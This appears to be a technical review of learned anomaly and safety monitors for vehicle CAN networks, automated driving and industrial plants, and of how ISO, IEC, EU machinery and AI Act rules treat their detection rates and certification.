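*Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant, 2026) tests a detector on attacks that were absent from its training data. For each message identifier, the detector computes 14 features over a window of recent messages, such as the time between messages and how much their contents vary. It subtracts the identifier's average in normal traffic from each feature and divides by the standard deviation in normal traffic. An isolation forest then gives the window an anomaly score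 based on how easily it can be separated from the rest of the data. The researchers trained the model only on normal traffic and chose a threshold that should flag about 1% of normal windows.

The table shows the results for recordings from a Hyundai Sonata. A window is a short run of messages with the same identifier.

| Attack | Attack windows flagged | Normal windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False engine speed | 99.9% | 0.4% |
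| False gear | 99.8% | 3.2% |
| Random messages | 98.1% | 14.7% |
| Flooding the network | 1.0% | 5.5% |

The detector flagged flooding less often than normal traffic. The flood used an identifier absent from normal traffic, so the detector had no baseline for it and used averages over all identifiers instead. A crude rule that flags unknown identifiers, one dominant identifier or a byte that never changes has an F1 above 0.99 on all four attacks, but it is of little use against attackers who reuse legitimate identifiers. On a second set of recordings, of such attacks, the learned detector flagged at least 99.7% of attack windows for five types of attack and 34% for the sixth, random messages. Using both the rule and the learned detector would protect a car better than using either alone.

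Even the lowest false alarm rate in the table, 0.4%, is high for a car. If the network produced 1,000 windows a second, the detector would raise about four false flags every second, so the car would need further software to decide which flags matter.

The detector also needs recalibrating for each model of car. When Hegde and colleagues moved it between datasets without recalibration, it failed on every transfer. In transfers between the Sonata and a Kia Soul, which share 22 identifiers, it still caught 94% to 98% of attack windows but also flagged 25% to 47% of normal ones.

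Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, found that performance similarly depended on the vehicle even when detectors trained on each car's own normal traffic. They compared five detectors on seven datasets, one of which applies identical attacks to two cars. A detector that learns which message values usually occur together had an F1 of 89% on the Renault Clio and 30% on the Opel Astra. On a Kia dataset its F1 was 80%, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on attacks and on normal traffic) was 50%, no better than guessing. For detectors that output a score, they used the threshold that gave the best F1, so those results are somewhat optimistic for unseen attacks.

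Many researchers don't test their detectors on unknown attacks. *can-train-and-test*, a dataset from four vehicles, has separate tests for unknown attacks and unknown vehicles. *Multi-Stage Knowledge-Distilled VGAE and GAT for Robust Controller-Area-Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses this dataset but reports results only for known attacks on known vehicles.

### Scoring what the driving system sees

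A driving network outputs a steering angle for every camera image, even when the scene is unusual. To detect such scenes, engineers can train an autoencoder on images of normal driving and add a monitor that raises an alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs a new image badly.

Stocco and Calzana (2019) presented SelfOracle, an early monitor of this kind, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving, and set the threshold so that 5% or 1% of normal errors should exceed it. They then ran three driving networks on three simulated tracks in darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

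With the 5% threshold, the version with the highest detection rate caught 405 of 526 such events (77%) and flagged 4.6% of windows in normal driving. With the 1% threshold, it caught 56% and flagged 0.2%. The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, which doesn't match its results table. At one window every three seconds, 4.6% is about 55 false alarms an hour, and 0.2% is two or three. The test was fairly easy because the weather worsened gradually and the images often looked unusual well before a crash.

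At Vanderbilt University, Koutsoukos applied conformal detection to a simulated emergency brake. The method compares each new score with scores from normal data. In the simulation, a network estimates the distance to a stopped car about 100 metres ahead while the vehicle travels at 90 to 100 km/h. The training images include only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100, so heavier rain is unfamiliar. At 100 km/h the car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so the monitor has very little time. In a separate test on airport images, a conformal monitor trained on aircraft and ground vehicles detected images of people with an AUROC of about 0.85.

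Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, tested monitors on Apollo, a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in simulations of cars cutting in on a highway and of an intersection without protected turns. One monitor followed SelfOracle's approach but reconstructed the messages between Apollo's modules instead of camera images. It trained only on driving that did not precede a collision. The other monitor predicted collisions and trained on both safe driving and crashes. The researchers set both thresholds to flag about 5% of safe frames, at 20 frames a second. The last column of the table follows from their published precision figures.

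| Situation and monitor | Frames flagged in the last 3 seconds before a crash | Crashes with any alarm | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, reconstruction | 11% | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Highway, collision predictor | 49% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Intersection, reconstruction | 23% | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 |
| Intersection, collision predictor | 65% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |

On the highway, the reconstruction monitor raised an alarm in nearly every crash, but also in every safe run, so its alarms were no help in predicting which runs would end badly. The collision predictor was clearly better, but it too raised a false alarm in most safe runs, which would be dangerous if the car braked hard at every alarm. Requiring three flagged frames in a row only reduced the number of highway runs with false alarms from 42 to 39.

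The predictor had also trained on crashes in the same two situations, so its advantage is little evidence of how well it would detect unseen hazards. Cheng and colleagues later gave it six more hours of simulation in each situation, chosen to expose its mistakes, and the share of pre-crash frames it flagged rose to 56% on the highway and 75% at the intersection.

### Unusual input and wrong output

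Reconstruction and conformal monitors measure how unusual an input is, but a passenger's safety depends on whether the car responds to it correctly. A driving system may respond correctly to a pink lorry even if its training data contained none, yet misjudge the distance to an ordinary grey one.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. In one of their examples, an image classifier is right on 93.7% of ordinary photographs and 80.4% of artificially brightened ones. If it sees 1,000 of each, it makes 63 errors on the ordinary photographs and 196 on the brightened ones. A perfect novelty detector, which flags every brightened photograph and no others, would catch 76% of these errors. However, 804 of its 1,000 alarms would be for photographs that the classifier got right.

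Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect novelty detectors in 54 tests with two networks. Even when the unusual images showed kinds of object the network had no label for, so that it got every one wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests, because the network also made errors on familiar images. The ranking of real monitors also changed when the researchers scored them on detecting errors instead of novelty. The networks were image classifiers, not driving systems, but the argument doesn't depend on the task.

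One difficulty with their proposal is that errors are harder to define in driving. Stocco and Calzana note that there is often no single correct steering angle, and that a small error may do no harm. They therefore counted crashes and departures from the road, which are easy to identify but result from many successive decisions.

Scoring monitors by errors also doesn't solve the problem of unseen faults, because a test can include only errors that someone has recorded. Guérin and colleagues recommend also including unusual images in the test. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is about landing aircraft by camera, treats their idea as a refinement of novelty detection and notes that many existing detectors can serve both purposes.

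Engineers can also make novelty scores more relevant to errors. Koutsoukos describes a score that gives more weight to the parts of an image that influence the network's output, so a badly reconstructed cloud adds less to the score than a badly reconstructed car. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) pairs a novelty monitor with one that compares different perception models, whose disagreement can reveal an error in a familiar scene. Its first evaluation was only qualitative and did not test the switch to a backup system.

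Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found that a monitor does not need access to the inner workings of the driving network. A monitor that read the internal state of a road-mapping network predicted large mapping errors with an AUROC of 0.780, while one that used only the network's outputs reached 0.825. For a network that plans the car's path, the figures were 0.868 with internal access and 0.924 with only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. These results weaken a common criticism of SelfOracle, reported in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), that it ignores the driving network's inner workings.

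### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera network works as designed but doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. It divides driving situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. The manufacturer has to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous situations until it meets a criterion the manufacturer has set and justified, and then keep watching for new hazards in service. A monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes is one way to reduce the risk. Tambon and colleagues reviewed the standard's earlier version and found no strict criteria for how a learned system should handle unfamiliar input.

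ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, show that the data are suitable, test the system, plan measures for its operation and combine the evidence in a safety argument. They set the target for a monitor themselves, as they do under ISO 21448.

Assessors have no pass mark to apply, so they must judge whether the manufacturer's argument supports the target the manufacturer has set. Manufacturers rarely publish these arguments, so it is hard to tell how strict assessors are about learned monitors.

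*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that nobody can justify an absolute detection rate for a learned monitor of unsuitable conditions, because nobody has a representative sample of those conditions. It suggests that an assessor could instead accept the monitor's false alarm rate and a comparison with other monitors, which are all that developers can measure.

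Unlike a learned monitor, a simple check can count towards the share of unsuitable use that a manufacturer claims to detect. Suppose a driving system is meant for use only in Germany, and driving abroad makes up half of all its unsuitable use. If a location check catches 99% of the driving abroad, the manufacturer can claim to detect 0.5 × 99% = 49.5% of unsuitable use. A learned monitor might catch much of the rest, such as strange weather or unfamiliar road layouts, but the manufacturer could not add those detections to the 49.5%.

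## Standards and law for machinery and process plants

Assessors treat a learned monitor in a factory or chemical plant mainly according to how much risk reduction the operator claims for it. IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511, divide such claims into safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on how often the function fails when needed.

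| Level | Share of demands on which the function may fail | Trials without a failure to support this, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Under 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | Under 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The last column comes from the formula for fault injection, not from the standards. Engineers normally calculate the failure probability from the parts' failure rates and the time between tests.

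As in the earlier tank example, the limits apply to the whole function, from sensor to valve, and to every demand, including those caused by unseen faults. Neither standard gives a method for estimating how many demands from unseen faults a learned detector will miss.

### What the standards say about AI

Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 does not give it a failure rate. Instead, the assessor checks how developers specified, designed, reviewed and tested it, using tables of techniques that the standard recommends or discourages at each safety integrity level. An assessor can trace a requirement for ordinary code from the specification to the lines that implement it, but can't do this for a neural network, because no particular line of its code detects, for example, a leaking seal.

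The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers can still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The entry is about software that helps to correct faults, so it is unclear whether it covers a monitor that only raises an alarm. IEC 61511 refers developers who write safety programs in general-purpose languages to IEC 61508, so the same tables will usually apply to a learned model in a chemical plant's safety system.

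Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that more recent industrial standards still mostly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software, with little advice on which models, tests or measures would show that it meets them. According to the German accident insurers' journal DGUV Forum (2025), a rigorous safety proof for AI systems is impossible with classical methods.

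### The limit of ten outside the safety system

A plant can avoid most of these requirements by keeping the monitor in its ordinary control system, but IEC 61511 then limits the claimed risk reduction to a factor of ten.

At the reactor described earlier, the monitor and its operators cut overheating from 0.1 events a year to 0.0198, a factor of about five. With an automatic shutdown, the factor is 8.5. Both are below the limit of ten, so the limit has no effect. If engineers improved the detector to flag 99% of dangerous faults, and the monitor was available and the shutdown worked 99% of the time, the system would prevent 97% of events. That is a factor of about 34, but the plant could still claim only a factor of ten.

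To claim more, the plant has to make the monitor part of the safety system and show that it meets at least SIL 1. The first automatic version would narrowly fail, because it misses 12% of events and SIL 1 requires under 10%. The improved version would meet the numerical requirement if its 99% detection rate held for every dangerous fault, including unlisted ones.

### Classifying three monitors

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, is a technical report that offers guidance without setting requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The report sorts these uses into levels:

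| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, but without making its decisions, as in diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Only in the development of a safety-related system, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions by the resulting function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
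| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

A second scale, the technology class, describes how well engineers can check the AI. Existing functional safety standards are enough to check Class I. Class II also requires other methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is enough to check Class III.

The advisory pump monitor is at level D if the plant's inspections and shutdown system don't change. It moves to level C if the shutdown system has to act more often because operators wait for the monitor before they intervene. A learned model that checks a safety transmitter for drift is at level A2, since it can report a bad transmitter but can't trip the reactor. A learned model that shuts the reactor down by itself is at level A1.

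Their technology classes are more debatable. A linear detector for three temperature sensors might qualify for Class I, because an engineer can calculate the smallest bias it is certain to catch. An autoencoder is probably Class II at best, and its class depends on what it is claimed to detect. Class II may be good enough for the transmitter check, since a transmitter fails in a limited number of ways and engineers can inject each of them many times. But if the reactor shutdown is supposed to catch faults that nobody has listed, the same autoencoder belongs in Class III for that purpose, because none of the methods described so far can show that it will catch them.

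### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and application examples. The comment period on the committee draft of the third part closed on April 11, 2026. That same month, Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute belongs to the working group, called the specification the most promising upcoming standard but wrote that nobody could use it yet.

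The British standards body BSI describes the new series as similar in scope to TR 5469. The series also covers AI used to verify safety functions and the effect of security threats on safety, and includes specific details on machine learning. The main change is that one part will contain requirements that an assessor could check a monitor against.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From January 20, 2027, manufacturers selling machinery in the European Union must also comply with the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on that date, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Some older documents give January 14, the date in the regulation before it was corrected.

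The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a safety component as a physical or digital part, including software, that meets all of these conditions:

- its purpose is to fulfil a safety function;
- its supplier sells it separately from the machine;
- its failure endangers people;
- the machine can run without it.

A program that stops a press when it detects abnormal motion near a worker could qualify, but the advisory pump monitor would not if it only helps staff plan maintenance.

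To count as machinery, equipment must have a drive system and at least one moving part, so the law covers a pump but not a plain reactor vessel. The law also excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, and nuclear machinery where compliance could undermine nuclear safety. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so the rules still apply.

Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that always need assessment by a notified body, which is a third party approved by a government. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". To be on the list, a category must present a serious risk and meet at least one further condition. These conditions include a lack of suitable standards and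 uncertainty in the methods of risk assessment, both of which would apply to a learned monitor.

A related category covers machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limits the compulsory assessment to the built-in system. Certificates are valid for up to five years from the date of issue. Manufacturers can obtain them early, but one issued on June 1, 2026 would be unusable for almost the first eight months of that period.

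The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that machine certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, and that a manufacturer can add a supplementary certificate covering only AI safety.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

Most plant monitors stop learning before installation. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model with fixed weights. Whether a manufacturer needs a notified body may depend on the answer.

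Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that frozen models do count, because the risk comes from behaviour learned from data, regardless of when the system learned it. Its example is a neural network with fixed weights that detects anomalies in manufacturing equipment. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* reaches the same conclusion, using a working definition that includes software trained before use. The institute has its own notified body, so its view has practical weight. But both organisations sell assessments and would gain customers from a broad definition.

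The wording of the law gives some support to the narrower reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise from "an intended evolution" of a machine's self-evolving behaviour after they put the machine on the market, according to a passage of the regulation quoted by IBF Solutions, a machinery safety software company. A frozen model has no such evolution. But the main reasons for requiring an outside assessment, the lack of standards and the uncertain risk, also apply to frozen models.

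The Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the matter in practice, but its chapter on AI safety functions was not ready in November 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission had released four other chapters by then, but that the editors of the Commission's guide still disagreed on this one. The Commission's guide won't be binding, so a court could interpret the law differently. Until the chapter is published, a manufacturer of a frozen safety monitor would be wise to go to a notified body, because skipping a required assessment could make the product illegal to sell, while an unnecessary one would take time and money.

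### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, covering risk management, data, records, human oversight and accuracy. A plant monitor can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

The first is through its use in critical infrastructure. The Act covers AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, running critical digital infrastructure, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production is not on this list. One of the Act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure. Components used only for cybersecurity are excluded, which rules out many of the network monitors described earlier.

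The second way an AI safety component can be high-risk is through product law, if it is part of a product that certain EU safety laws cover and that needs a third-party assessment. These laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, so a machine-learned shutdown function on a chemical reactor could be high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance, convenience, quality control and the like do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

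A monitor sold to a waterworks for planning pump maintenance isn't a safety component, because the pumps are as safe as they were before if it fails. The same monitor is a safety component if the supplier sells it to close a valve before a main bursts. Classification is harder when a waterworks buys the maintenance version and then cancels its inspections, because a missed fault could now put people in danger even though the supplier never intended the monitor to replace inspections. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) promises practical examples for the product route, but it was still a draft in May, before the new definition became law.

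The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules:

| Kind of monitor | Main AI requirements apply from | Under which law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 | AI Act |
| Safety component of pressure equipment or other listed products | August 2, 2028 | AI Act |
| Safety component of machinery | By August 2, 2028 | Machinery Regulation |

Machinery has a separate row because the amendment took it out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). Until the detailed AI requirements arrive, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety components under general machinery requirements, for up to 18 months from January 2027. EUROGIP notes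 that no harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation yet. Until they do, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards once those are available.

A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a monitor before the AI Act's deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Suppliers that regularly retrain their monitors will need to know whether retraining counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some municipal waterworks, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

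The two laws also differ in who checks the monitor. A notified body must assess a self-evolving safety component for a machine, while the provider of a monitor for a water or electricity network can assess its own system, even though that monitor may protect far more people.

### What certification bodies offer

Certification bodies have begun to sell assessments of learned safety functions, but there is little public evidence of what they accept. The Danish Technological Institute describes itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine such functions. Its example is a camera that detects people near robots. This is an easier case than a detector for unseen faults because the developer knows what the camera has to find. Neither the institute's service description nor Intertek's article names a learned monitor that has passed an assessment.

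TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Süd, two large German testing companies, lead working groups in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery. The Co-ordination's agreed recommendations on AI cover what to assess and who may assess it, but include no test for detection. The Norwegian company DNV has published a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, in which developers support claims about a system with arguments and evidence, much as in AMLAS.

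Buyers should therefore read a certificate's scope closely. A certificate for the computer that runs a monitor, or for the supplier's development process, does not show how many faults the monitor catches. Even a certificate for the detection function would normally apply only to one version of the model and to stated faults and operating conditions.

### Detection figures

None of the standards and laws in force requires a detection figure for unseen faults.

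| Document | Status in late 2026 | Figures that bear on detection |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Published standard | Failure limits for each SIL; diagnostic coverage of 60%, 90% and 99% |
| IEC 61511 | Published standard | The same SILs; a factor of ten outside the safety system |
| TR 5469 | Published guidance | No required detection rate |
| TS 22440 | In development | None in its published scope |
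| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | No required detection rate |
| AI Act | High-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 | No fixed rate; the provider sets test thresholds and declares the accuracy |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a stated detection rate. Providers of high-risk systems must choose metrics and thresholds before testing, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. A provider could meet the second requirement by declaring that its monitor detected 95% of injected bearing faults. That figure would be useful to a buyer if the provider also stated the false alarm rate and listed the faults it had injected.

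Kurzidem and colleagues show that setting a detection target is hard even for something familiar. They were developing a system to stop a robot arm when a person comes near, and their top-level requirement was that a forceful collision should be improbable. Parts of this requirement were easy to make precise. For instance, they assumed that people walk at up to 1.6 metres a second. If detection and stopping together took 0.7 seconds (an illustrative figure), the system would have to react while the person was at least 1.1 metres away.

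But they considered it impossible to derive a definite performance requirement for the learned model, so the training data in effect served as the specification. Their approach was to build the model, test it, study its mistakes and repeat until the evidence supported a safety argument.

If the model still falls short, their process has the developers go back and renegotiate the requirement with the others involved in the project. This is reasonable when other equipment can take over some of the protection. An assessor should check that the other equipment does so, and that the new target was not simply set to the rate the model reached.
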